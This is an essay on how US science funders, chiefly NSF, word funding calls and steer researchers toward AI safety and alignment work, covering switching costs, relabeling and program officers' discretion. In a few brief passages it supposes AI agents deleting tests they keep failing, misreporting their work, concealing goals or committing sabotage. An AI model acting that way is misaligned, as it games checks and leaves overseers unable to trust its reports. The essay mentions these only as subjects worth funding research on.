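None of these calls is specifically about AI agents, but a recent NSF opportunity, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Ecosystems*, sounds as if it might suit the psychologist or the computer scientist. It is a "Dear Colleague Letter," a notice encouraging proposals on a subject under an existing program. Jamison (2026) covered it on February 24 in *NSF Encourages PESOSE Proposals Focused on AI Agent Protocols*, and Granted AI, a commercial grant-search service, listed a deadline of September 1, 2026.

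The letter opens by describing agents that can run for long periods, write and debug code, buy goods and operate laboratory equipment. NSF then asks for work on protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different organizations exchange messages and use each other's tools. It compares them to TCP/IP, the rules for sending data across the internet. The priorities are interoperability, large networks of agents, security, uses in open science, partnerships and training. The security priority includes methods for verifying an agent's identity, controlling what it may access and recording what it does.

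Such protocols could stop an impostor from giving an agent orders, or stop an agent from opening files it has no permission to see, but they would not stop an agent with valid credentials from deleting the tests it keeps failing. The computer scientist could use NSF's interest in "end-to-end auditability" to propose a tamper-proof record that people could use to check an agent's reports. That would be worthwhile engineering, but it would not show whether and when models misreport. The psychologist's study has no obvious place because it experiments on people, and the parent program exists to strengthen open-source projects and the organizations that manage them.

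This letter would count as NSF support for research on AI agents, but most of the research it encourages has little to do with whether agents do what people intend.

### Sixteen years of defense calls

The US Department of Defense provides a longer record of how funders word AI calls. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from the government's grants database and kept 7,187 PDF documents that the department issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They made the documents searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find recurring programs, and used software to sort passages by topic. They then closely read selected documents from three recurring basic research programs, along with DARPA calls that mention AI. They chose these documents by judgment and describe their results as indicative, so the study gives examples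 but not frequencies.

The main pattern that "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" finds in the wording of calls is "one small problem." Funding officials praise a technique, name a limitation that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and ask researchers to remove the limitation. In a 2021 call, for example, officials noted the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games like chess and Go and then questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The realistic conditions are often military, so researchers who try to remove the limitation often end up studying how to make the technique work in military settings.

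Widder and colleagues found that even calls for basic research, supposedly done without a particular use in view, can tie the work to military purposes. A 2024 fellowship call invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Over several years, the fellowship's neuroscience topic moved from helping soldiers recover from brain injuries toward connecting soldiers with AI systems.

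Officials also changed their minds about methods. In 2017 and 2018 some criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls prohibited it, which is about the strongest filter a call can contain. That prohibition disappeared within a few years. From about 2020 officials increasingly treated AI as inevitable, while still acknowledging that deep learning offered few guarantees about behavior.

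Several of the DARPA calls are close to alignment research. In one from 2022, officials described trust as key to the department's adoption of autonomous systems and asked for AI whose behavior people could rely on. The need for trust is a reason to fund research on assurance, but a team asking how to make a drone reliable enough to act alone fits the call much more easily than one asking which decisions people should never hand over to machines.

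Widder and colleagues are open critics of military research, and the "one small problem" pattern is weaker evidence than they suggest. Any call has to name something unsolved. NSF did the same in 2023 when it described the spread of machine learning and then the lack of safety guarantees. The limitation officials choose and the setting in which they want it solved are more informative.

The study also covers only the calls, not the resulting research, so it can't show that anyone changed their research questions. Some of its evidence suggests that academics influenced the calls. Techniques appeared in defense calls shortly after they became prominent among academics, and Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment." If academics supply the methods and officials supply the setting, a call may influence what a method is used for more than which methods people study.

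### Fewer and broader calls

NSF is now giving up much of this control over wording. It plans to cut the number of calls from more than 200 to about 100, according to *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review* (Klein, 2026). Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told its board in February 2026 that applicants would spend less time working out "which of our pigeonholes they fit into." Staffing is another reason, since every call needs people to write and run it, and NSF had about 1,300 employees at the time, down from roughly 2,000 in 2024.

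NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists 12 calls, ten of which cover whole disciplines or large parts of one, such as physics, chemistry or the geosciences. One names a specific topic, computing with waves. The only call from the computing directorate, Expeditions in Computing, is for ambitious research agendas on subjects that applicants choose. In biology, a single call now covers areas that used to have their own programs, according to NSF's *BIO Newsletter* (2026).

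The National Institutes of Health made a similar change in 2025. It began posting "highlighted topics," which are subjects its institutes would like to see studied. Researchers apply through general announcements instead of a separate call for each topic.

A narrow call requires officials to guess which questions will matter in several years, when the papers come out. The officials who wrote Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in early 2023 could not have known how much work people would soon hand to AI agents. Under a broad call, a researcher can propose a study of those agents as soon as problems with them appear. Broad calls also let applicants propose a good question without distorting it to fit a poor description.

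The first loss for the funder is a budget reserved for safety. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had $10 million a year for safety, equal to about 3.6 percent of Future CoRe's $280 million a year. Safety teams competed only with each other for that money, and NSF expected to spend all of it on them. Future CoRe could spend more than that share on safety, or nothing, depending on who applies and what reviewers like.

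Without call-specific criteria, NSF also can't use Future CoRe to require a validation plan from everyone working on safety, or to reject projects that merely improve accuracy. It loses a way to build a field, too. NSF required the safety program's grantees to budget for an annual meeting because it wanted a community of researchers who both build safe systems and reason rigorously about them, whereas grantees under an open call have no such reason to meet.

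Relabeling also makes measurement harder, because it affects which proposals an evaluator counts as AI safety research before comparing winners with near misses from an open call.

Klein also reports that Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska, a member of NSF's board, worries that fewer calls could hurt junior faculty who need a first grant. If these researchers are the most willing to take up a new subject, fewer calls would hurt alignment research more than older fields.

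NSF still names topics, however, and increasingly does so in letters. In a *Dear Colleague Letter* on the Genesis Mission, the agency encourages researchers to submit relevant proposals to calls that are already open. The letter on AI agents works in much the same way. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) told researchers in September to expect a series of these letters over the following weeks and months.

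A letter is quick to write and easy to drop when priorities change. But the Genesis Mission letter sends applicants to existing calls, under those calls' rules, so a team can respond by adding a paragraph to a proposal it was going to submit anyway. NSF's old safety program made such relabeling harder, because a proposal needed four sections on safety before anyone would read it. Replacing calls with letters therefore probably leads to more relabeled projects for each one that changes direction, though nobody has measured this.

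NSF may soon be able to test how the breadth of a call affects what researchers study. In October 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience to study how scientists respond to new ways of reviewing and funding research. The agency could issue a letter on some subjects and a targeted call on others, then compare what researchers in each group go on to study. When it released the August calls, NSF promised to assess changes in proposal design, award length, review methods and funding speed, but it did not include the breadth of calls.

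### "Super Intelligence" as a label

A funder can also rename a whole field without writing a new call. In July 2026, NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* listed "Artificial Intelligence and human-AI teaming" among its focus areas. NSF has since retitled its agencywide AI page *Super Intelligence*, and describes itself there as a major funder of "SI research." It has also invited proposals connected with its "Presidential SI Challenge," formerly the AI Challenge.

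The new name probably comes from the White House. NASA's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, updated November 2026) attributes the agency's own change of terms to the executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" of September 29, 2026.

Alignment researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and some study how people could control such a system. NSF now uses the term for ordinary machine learning too. In October it wrote of plans to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery," by which it meant using AI in science. A biologist who uses a neural network to count cells can now truthfully describe the project as super intelligence research, and has some incentive to do so.

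Applicants have an unusually clear reason to relabel their work, because only the name has changed, not the research questions. In keyword counts of federal research, grants on "artificial intelligence" should fall from late 2026 and grants on "super intelligence" should rise, even if every scientist carries on with the same work. A search for "superintelligence" used to be a rough way to find research on controlling very powerful AI, but in NSF's records it will now also return the cell counter.

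## How far researchers change topic for money

A biologist can rename a cell-counting project in an afternoon, but moving to a different question can take years. Whether a researcher will do that for a grant comes down to a simple rule. The researcher applies if

*p* × *V* > *A* + *S*

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *V* is what the grant is worth to the researcher, which may be less than the award amount if the laboratory is already well funded. The grant's expected value is *pV*, so a grant worth $1 million to the researcher, with a one-in-five chance of success, has an expected value of $200,000. The cost of applying, *A*, is mostly the time spent writing, plus the value of any other proposal the researcher could have written instead. The switching cost, *S*, covers months of reading, new equipment or data, and the papers, contacts and reputation the researcher would have gained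 by staying with the old topic.

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for research on human supervision of AI agents, applicants have a one-in-five chance of winning, and writing a proposal takes $15,000 worth of time (all these numbers are invented). The expected award is then $200,000. A psychologist who has studied trust in autopilots for ten years would give up almost nothing by switching topic, so applying is easily worthwhile. A specialist in website design would give up $250,000 worth of other work, for a total cost of $265,000, and so would not apply. To attract the website specialist, the funder would have to raise the award above $1.325 million or the chance of winning above 26.5 percent.

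Under the rule, researchers pay the whole cost of switching before they know the result, but in practice they pay much of it only if they win. If the website specialist spends $50,000 on preliminary experiments and would spend the other $200,000 only after winning, a win is worth $800,000. A one-in-five chance of winning is then worth $160,000, against $65,000 in upfront costs, so the specialist should now apply. A funder that requires preliminary results therefore makes switching much more expensive, even if it offers the same money.

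### Twenty million possible applications

Economists can infer something about how hard it is for researchers to change topic from the funding calls they enter and the ones they ignore. Myers did this for biomedical scientists in *The Elasticity of Science*, using the NIH's requests for applications and a similar type of announcement that also reserves money. A typical call set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children, according to Myers's 2019 summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. Scientists who skipped a call could still propose their own questions in the NIH's open competitions.

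About 140,000 scientists could have applied to the calls, which made 20.2 million possible pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists submitted roughly 11,000 applications, or one for every 1,800 pairings.

Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the text of the call's objectives with the scientist's earlier publications. The comparison used the algorithm behind "related articles" on PubMed, the main database of medical papers. The algorithm multiplies each term's weight in one document by its weight in the other, then adds up the products. A term's weight rises when a document uses it often and falls with the square root of how common it is elsewhere. If one term is four times as common as another, it has half the weight in each document and adds a quarter as much to the similarity score. Two documents that both mention "dengue" repeatedly therefore score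 much higher than two that both mention "patients".

Myers then estimated how similarity and money each affect the chance that a scientist applies. Scientists know that a large call will attract many rivals, and some stay away for that reason, which makes them look less interested in money than they are. To correct for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of entering each call, then added up the predictions for all the others to estimate how many rivals each scientist expected. The final model included this estimate alongside similarity and money.

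In one version of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a call's budget raised the chance of applying by 2.4 in 10,000 before the correction and 4.1 in 10,000 after it. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance by 17.5 in 10,000, over four times the corrected effect of budget. In other versions, which measured similarity differently, that ratio ranged from about three to nearly six.

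Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV might look just as close to an outsider, but it is one standard deviation further away, which is about as far as the average NIH applicant moves. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding for the more distant project to make it equally attractive to the scientist. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity to a call is roughly 100 times larger than that of being at the 80th percentile. Nearly all the interest in a call comes from people who already work on something very close to it.

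### What the estimate includes

The fourfold figure includes more than the switching cost in the rule above. Scientists who move far from their own subject also write less convincing proposals, so they are less likely to win. The model combines this effect with the switching cost because the data can't show which of the two kept a scientist away.

Myers also assumed that scientists see every call. Many probably don't, especially when a call comes from an unfamiliar part of the NIH. The model would then count scientists who never saw a call as reluctant to switch topics, and so overestimate the cost of switching. Advertising a call more widely might bring in some researchers from distant topics for very little money.

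Scientists also often change topic by one standard deviation without a fourfold increase in funding. They follow a surprising result or a new collaborator, and choose the new topic themselves. The estimate is better read as the price of moving scientists to a topic the funder chose than as the price of changing topic in general.

The NIH paid far less than this price. Awards from targeted calls were about 8 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and period, and 12 to 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. With premiums this small, the calls would mostly have attracted scientists who needed to change topic only a little.

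### Were the targeted grants worth it?

Winning a targeted grant led researchers to publish more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Myers found this by comparing winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who missed out by chance because of the NIH's budget that year.

It is less clear how long this lasted. In the 2019 summary, Myers wrote that both effects faded after four to five years. In the 2024 lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers answered "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist. The published paper's appendix follows scientists for only five years after the decision, so it can't show what they studied after that.

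Before the NIH's decision, applicants' papers had an average similarity of 83 to the call they entered. Afterwards, the average for winners and losers together was 59. Part of the drop may come from applicants who published little after the decision, but it also suggests that many scientists apply when their work already matches a call, then move on to other subjects. A grant would steer these scientists more by keeping them on the subject longer than by drawing them to it.

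Myers found no sign that targeted grants bought less research than open grants, even though changing topic might be expected to make scientists less productive. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications, in journals of about the same standing. The published paper concludes that the additional costs of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants, so the finding is as much about who applies as about the grants. It might not hold at a larger scale, because the NIH used targeted calls sparingly in the period studied, and an agency that moved most of its budget into them would soon run out of productive scientists who were already close to the subject.

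### One million dollars or four

People who cite this research often give different figures for how much funding it takes to get a researcher to change topic. The 2018 working paper estimated that a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, "an extra $1 million per year". The 2019 summary gave roughly $4 million for a 30 percent change. The published version gives no dollar figure in its abstract but keeps the fourfold ratio in its appendix.

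These are probably the same estimate in different units. According to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the working paper, a standard deviation corresponds to a drop of about 30 percent in similarity, and the grants typically last four years. An extra $1 million a year for four years is $4 million. The slides give the elasticity, the percentage change in similarity for each 1 percent change in expected funding, as about 0.1. At that rate, quadrupling the funding, a 300 percent increase, also corresponds to a change of about 30 percent in similarity.

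The ratio is safer to use outside medicine than the dollar figures, which depend on the size of biomedical grants. It applies to expected funding, so a funder can reach it by accepting more proposals as well as by making larger awards. If one proposal in five normally succeeds, accepting four in five would quadruple the expected value of applying without enlarging any grant, but the funder would have to accept many proposals it would normally reject.

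### What this implies for AI

The 11 awards in the first round of NSF's safety program averaged $991,000, a quarter of Myers's $4 million. At odds of one in five, the expected value of applying was about $198,000, or a twentieth of Myers's figure. But that figure reflects the costs of biomedical laboratories, so a ratio is a better basis for comparison in computing. A researcher could get about $800,000 from today's open computing call for a typical four-year project at $200,000 a year, and the average safety award was about 1.2 times as large. To offer four times the expected value at the same odds, NSF would have had to pay $3.2 million per safety project, more than double the program's maximum.

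Better odds could have closed some of the gap. If safety applicants had been twice as likely to win, the expected value of applying would have been about 2.5 times that of applying for an ordinary grant. If computing researchers resemble biomedical ones, that is still too little to get the average scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, but it would be enough for control engineers who already worked on safe robots.

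Computing researchers probably spend less to change topic than biomedical researchers do. A single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs over $100,000 and may be useless for studying a different disease. The chips that train a model to play games can also train one to supervise another model. An economist who takes up alignment has no laboratory to replace, and a theorist may need only time. Software and datasets are often free to copy.

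But equipment is only part of the switching cost. A researcher who has spent ten years on databases knows which problems are still open, which reviewers to convince and where to send students for jobs. Little of this carries over to research on AI agents. The Zika scientist in Myers's example could have kept the same monkeys and much of the equipment, yet the estimated price of switching was still fourfold. This suggests that computing researchers would switch for less money than biomedical researchers, though perhaps the gap is smaller than the difference in equipment implies. Myers's data cover only biomedicine, so the size of the gap is a guess.

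High switching costs also have a benefit. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists can improve a technology that sells today or one that may sell later. They put too little effort into the second because someone else may overtake them before it becomes profitable. Researchers who find it hard to leave an unfashionable subject partly correct this. Some of the people who studied how to control advanced AI before there was much funding for it may have been such researchers.

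### The penalty for changing topic

Researchers who do switch topics tend to produce less successful work, which helps explain why they demand so much money to do it. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researchers had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had.

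To test whether the penalty arises only because researchers switch when their old work is going badly, Hill and colleagues also studied outside shocks that pushed or pulled people into new subjects, including the COVID-19 pandemic. They again found a penalty. A targeted funding call is a similar but milder push.

The penalty for changing fields likely arises because researchers leave their expertise, reputation and professional networks behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that Hill and colleagues found support for this explanation. If so, the penalty may be smaller in a field as young as alignment, where few people have a long head start. Nobody has tested this, and a newcomer to alignment still loses the reputation built up elsewhere.

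In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of changing topic. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. If papers by researchers who switch topics take longer to be noticed, counting citations after only a few years will understate their impact.

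The penalty for changing topic can matter more to the researcher than to the funder. Someone who moves from website design to supervising AI agents may publish papers that get fewer citations, which could hurt their chances of promotion. The funder may still prefer those papers because it wanted to know about supervision. Funders offer money because these interests differ, and a funder that later judges its grantees by citations weakens that incentive.

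### Larger and longer grants

If funding for a particular topic does so little to change what researchers study, perhaps larger or longer grants for research on any topic would give them the freedom to explore. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors across the sciences at 150 leading American research universities to imagine receiving such a grant, with a randomly chosen size and length. Each professor picked the changes they would make from a list of five options, one of which was to pursue "projects less related to your current work".

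Professors offered larger grants were more likely to expand their existing projects and less likely to explore. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. All these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent, about as much as a funder might realistically do, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points.

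The professors were asked about hypothetical money, and they may not know what they would do with real money. The survey also didn't directly test the effect of targeted calls, since the grant had no required subject. But it is evidence against the idea that a funder could get more alignment research simply by making its general computing grants more generous, because most recipients would do more of what they do now.

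Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how the winners work. The average professor would give up about $50,000 to get an extra year, and valued a 1 percent increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. Professors with expensive research cared even more about money. A long, small grant should therefore appeal relatively more to a theorist than to someone who trains large models, so a safety program could shift its mix of applicants by changing the size and length of its grants, without changing their stated topic.

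Funders can also pay for the switch itself. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, launched one in 2022. Its Pivot Fellowship supports researchers who want to move into a new field, according to Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, which describes finding a mentor in that field as one of the keys to success. The fellowship lowers the rule's *S* directly, whereas an ordinary call offers a larger *V* to outweigh it.

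### Relabeling

Researchers who can relabel existing work to fit a funding call have to change almost nothing, so they will apply for much less money than researchers who would have to change direction. Offering more money persuades more researchers to change direction, but the funder also has to pay more to those who only relabel their work.

Suppose a funder has $20 million for research on supervising AI agents. At $1 million each, it can make 20 grants, and 4 go to people who switched topic. It then doubles the award to attract more switchers. Now it can make only 10 grants, and 5 go to switchers. The funder has gained only one switcher, although their share of the grants rose from a fifth to half. These numbers are invented, and a funder that could recognize relabeled proposals would do better.

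Changes of topic made for money are hard to recognize from the outside. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from health research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the descriptions of projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the content of the resulting papers. The funders' strategies clearly changed the project descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers.

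This gap between promised and published research could come from relabeling, where a team promises research on patients to win the grant, then publishes the laboratory studies it had planned all along. The same gap would appear if the team sincerely tried to work with patients and found it too difficult. The study attributes the gap to structural constraints on producing health knowledge, so its results are closer to an upper limit on relabeling than a measure of it.

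The similarity scores in Myers's study also hint that some applicants may interpret distant calls in ways that suit them. If applicants moved exactly as far as a call required, their past papers would be as far from their proposals as from the call, but the two distances differed. When one applicant was twice as close to the call as another, the closer applicant's proposal was more similar to their past work by a fixed amount, not by a factor of two. However, a text comparison can't distinguish reinterpreting a call from really changing topic.

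Interviews can reveal motives that text analysis misses. For *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed physicists in Germany and Australia about how they adapt to their funding conditions. She has continued this research with Jochen Gläser. An interviewer can ask which parts of a proposal the scientist meant to carry out and which were included for the funder. Scientists have some reason to be discreet, but less than in a report to the agency that funded them. Interviews with a few dozen people can show how relabeling happens, but they can't establish what share of a program's money goes to relabeled work.

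An evaluator could fairly easily repeat the comparison of project descriptions and papers for AI safety programs. They could count how many papers from NSF's safety grants contain the safety properties and tests that the proposals promised, then compare those papers with what the same researchers published before 2023.

### Students and newcomers

Bringing students into alignment research should cost less than recruiting professors from other fields, because students have fewer papers and contacts and less equipment to leave behind. Many students change field anyway. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large public research university between 2013 and 2023, and found that 38.5 percent were for a different subject from the applicant's previous degree.

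Changing field also put these applicants at a modest disadvantage. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Students who changed field and enrolled also graduated more slowly, with a 10.7 percent lower rate of graduating at any given time. They published about as much as other students, and their papers received about as many citations.

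The lower rates could partly reflect differences that the university didn't record, such as how well an applicant understood the new subject. Xiang and colleagues found that the penalty was about three-quarters smaller among applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, although the difference was not statistically significant on their main measure. A funder could pay for summer projects in which undergraduates from mathematics or psychology work with an alignment researcher, who could then recommend them.

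This small penalty and Myers's fourfold price measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that students are far cheaper to steer. Xiang and colleagues observed students who had already chosen to move, and nobody offered them money to do it. Their study shows that moving early is common and carries only a small penalty. That makes it plausible that students could be steered cheaply, but the study can't show how many more would move for a fellowship.

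Targeted grants to professors are probably a poor way to find out how readily students change topic for money. Among the NIH applicants in Myers's productivity analysis, 19.5 percent of those who answered targeted calls were new investigators, compared with 25.9 percent in the open competitions. New investigators already have laboratories, so they aren't students, but the figures don't support the idea that targeted calls especially attract people early in their careers. Most doctoral students never respond to a call, because a professor wins the grant and then hires them. The money therefore reaches only students whose professors were willing to enter the field. Fellowships that students can take to any adviser avoid this problem, as long as enough advisers know the subject.

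A sudden increase in money can also raise salaries instead of the number of researchers. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) describes a study by the economist Austan Goolsbee in which each 10 percent increase in government research spending went with a 4 to 5 percent rise in the wages of scientists in the targeted areas. Later work by Bound and colleagues, using more detailed data on university faculty, did not find the same response. If Goolsbee was right, the cause is probably the length of scientific training, which keeps new people from entering the field quickly.

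Recruiting students through a program that may not last is also risky because training takes years. When Congress doubled the NIH's budget over several years from 1998, it drew in young scientists whom the agency could not keep funding once growth stopped. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen proposed "bridge" funding to support researchers through such declines. A student who entered the field through a four-year project under NSF's archived safety program could likewise finish a doctorate just as funding for the next step disappears.

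The delay between funding and results matters more in AI than in most sciences. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 because of a new fellowship will probably finish around 2032, after several more generations of AI systems. An established researcher on autopilots could publish a study of today's agents within a year or two, and would cost more only if the funding call required a substantial change of subject. When a question needs an answer soon, a funder may do better to fund the researchers already closest to it, even though many of them would have done similar work anyway.

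## What program officers decide themselves

A funder that wants a study of how people supervise AI agents could support a researcher who studies autopilots and can start next month, or a website design specialist who would need a year to catch up but might notice something new. At NSF, a program officer usually makes that choice and can influence the outcome at several points, starting before either researcher submits a proposal.

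### From the first email to the final budget

Researchers can send an officer a short "concept outline" to ask whether an idea fits. NSF requires one for some kinds of proposal, including exploratory grants. The officer then decides whether the researcher may submit a full proposal, and NSF won't review one submitted without permission, according to *Chapter I* of the agency's rulebook, which covers preparing to apply.

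Exploratory grants are the easiest way for an officer to back an unusual idea because they skip outside review. Their $400,000 limit covers up to two years and includes overhead. For the psychologist's study of people supervising an AI agent, hiring 60 programmers for 40 hours each at $75 an hour would cost $270,000 if overhead adds 50 percent to direct costs, leaving $130,000 for students and everything else. An officer who wasn't interested could end the study with a short email, and it would never appear among NSF's rejected proposals because the psychologist never submitted one.

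When a full proposal reaches the wrong program, the officer usually tries to move it to a better one, according to NSF slides posted by Jackson State University (2019). This helps projects that fall between fields. The psychologist's study might look like psychology to a computing officer and like software engineering to a psychology officer, so whether it stays under consideration could depend on one of them calling the other.

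Program officers now have more reason to return proposals without review. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a December staff memorandum, told offices to drop any local practice that discouraged officers from returning proposals that break the rules. It also told officers to make full use of software that flags such proposals. Officers can now return a proposal that contains every required section if it has too little content for reviewers to judge. A theorist with a promising argument about AI agents but only a sketch of a research plan is more likely to have a proposal returned under this rule than an engineer with a list of experiments.

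Choosing reviewers probably gives the officer more influence than any other step. An alignment researcher might be impressed by a proposal on whether AI models conceal their goals, while a control engineer might see it as speculation. NSF's *Chapter III*, the rulebook's section on review, advises officers to choose reviewers whose specialties complement each other. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they don't want, but the officer can ignore both lists.

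Program officers find reviewers through their own knowledge of the field, the proposal's references, conference programs, journal searches and lists of past reviewers, according to NSF slides posted by Regis University. An officer who knows little about alignment has to rely on the other sources. Picking reviewers from the references favors the applicant, who chose them, and reusing past reviewers favors the kind of work the program already funds.

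Program officers also have few alignment reviewers to choose from. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer told its board that the agency struggles to recruit reviewers in small research communities and fast-moving technologies (Cobb 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). Alignment is both small and fast-moving, and many of its experts have written papers together or work for AI companies, which can disqualify them. As a first step, NSF plans to revise its conflict-of-interest rules. Looser rules would give officers more experts to choose from, but some of those experts would know the applicant well.

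Program officers don't have to follow the reviewers' ranking. NSF declined 4,262 proposals rated "Very Good" or higher in 2019, worth $2.8 billion, according to FABBS (2021), a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. For comparison, *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (Rissi, 2023) reports that NSF made 11,344 awards in fiscal 2021. Officers could therefore have replaced many of the winning proposals without funding any that reviewers considered weak.

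*Merit Review Facts*, an older NSF guide for applicants, shows that the agency has long encouraged officers to use this freedom. Its governing board has also endorsed it.

Balancing a portfolio can help an unusual safety proposal, because an officer with forty projects on making AI more capable may want one on whether people can control it. It can also hurt the next safety proposal, since the officer may feel that the subject is now covered. An officer who sees alignment as one topic will stop adding safety projects sooner than one who sees interpretability, human supervision and formal proof as separate topics.

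Finally, the officer decides how much of the project to fund. The officer can discuss a smaller budget with the applicant, and a cut of 10 percent or more requires a matching reduction in the project's scope. Cutting the psychologist's study from 60 programmers to 40 might save it but make rare failures of supervision harder to detect. If a failure occurs once in 50 sessions and each programmer does one session, the chance of seeing at least one falls from 70 percent to 55 percent.

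NSF now discourages these negotiations unless the officer needs them to make a decision or meet legal requirements. It has also banned across-the-board budget cuts made to fund more projects. Funded researchers are therefore more likely to run the study they proposed, but officers have less opportunity to improve it. An officer who thinks a study of accidental errors should also cover deliberate sabotage has to raise this before the researcher applies.

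### Fewer reviews and less discussion

NSF's December 2025 memorandum made program officers more important by reducing how much outside review they must obtain. Before the change, outside experts reviewed about 98 percent of NSF's proposals. Rissi found that in fiscal 2021, proposals judged only by a panel averaged 3.8 reviewers, and those that also received separate written reviews averaged 4.8. NSF now encourages officers to plan only as many reviews as they need to meet the new minimum of two.

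Besides clearing its backlog, NSF wanted to commit its 2026 budget by the end of September. It also argued that scientists receive too many requests to review, and that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without three reviews. The changes originated in a survey of NSF staff.

Under the memorandum, an NSF employee may write one of the two reviews only in rare cases, when an officer has tried and failed to get two outside reviews. The employee must know the subject and have no conflict of interest, but can be the officer handling the proposal, who also makes the recommendation based on those reviews. NSF's public notice of the change, issued a week later, omits the limit to rare cases.

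NSF program officers can now skip the panel discussion for high-scoring proposals as well as low-scoring ones. NSF also removed a rule that let panelists ask to discuss a proposal the officer had set aside. If two panelists score a strange proposal on AI deception poorly, a colleague who sees promise in it can no longer insist that the panel discuss it.

When a panel does discuss a proposal, NSF wants most summaries to be three to five sentences long. Applicants still receive the individual reviews, but a short summary is less likely to explain whether the panel disliked the idea or couldn't follow it. A newcomer to alignment, such as an economist whose first proposal failed, may need to know this.

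McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics think the changes will make NSF worse at finding the best proposals. The changes are also hard to reconcile with a report that NSF's own board released the same month. The board wants more detailed reviews, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Monmouth University's grants office argues that having fewer reviewers puts more emphasis on clarity and fit with the program than on speculative potential.

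Whether fewer reviews hurt unusual proposals depends on what the officer does with disagreement. Suppose three in ten qualified reviewers would love a proposal and the rest would dislike it:

| Outcome (invented proposal) | Two reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loves it | 51% | 76% |
| All of them love it | 9% | Under 1% |

A program officer who will fund a proposal on the strength of one enthusiastic review will find more such proposals when each has four reviewers instead of two. If the officer wants unanimous praise, divisive proposals are funded more often with two reviewers, largely because both happen to like the proposal. Cutting the number of reviews therefore hurts unusual research most under officers willing to take risks.

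Faster decisions are valuable, and NSF aims to give 75 percent of applicants an answer within six months. A slightly worse decision that comes three months earlier may be worth accepting for a study of today's AI agents, but not for a mathematical theory of agents, which will be just as useful next year.

NIH has similarly cut the share of applications its panels discuss in most meetings from about half to 30–35 percent, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Panels mark the middle third "competitive but not discussed," and NIH still considers those applications for funding. Staff can therefore choose from many applications that no panel has discussed.

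### More discretion, with approval from above

The White House also wants officers to have more authority. In their July 2026 memorandum on research priorities, Kratsios and Vought urged agencies to give program officers "genuine discretion" to define technical problems and build a portfolio. They suggested recruiting leading scientists, entrepreneurs and philanthropists for limited terms, and asked the largest research agencies for plans within 90 days.

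They also suggested "golden tickets," which let a single reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that a panel would probably reject. According to Stone, NSF has said it will try them. A golden ticket could save the proposal on AI deception that the panelist can no longer bring up for discussion. But the officer still chooses the reviewers, so an alignment proposal benefits only if the officer has invited someone likely to use a ticket on it.

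Mervis reported in *Panel Weighs Overhaul Of NSF's Grant System* that an earlier internal NSF panel also recommended giving officers more autonomy and relying less on outside reviewers.

President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register), limits program officers' discretion. It forbids the senior appointees who review calls and awards to "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendations, and it requires awards to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Review panels or program staff must discuss applications with an appointee, or someone the appointee designates, before the agency issues awards.

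Appointees review awards every year for progress and consistency with agency priorities, and this review must include a way to hold the officials who selected the awards accountable. An officer might reasonably worry about backing a four-year project on AI deception if the subject could stop being a priority in the second year.

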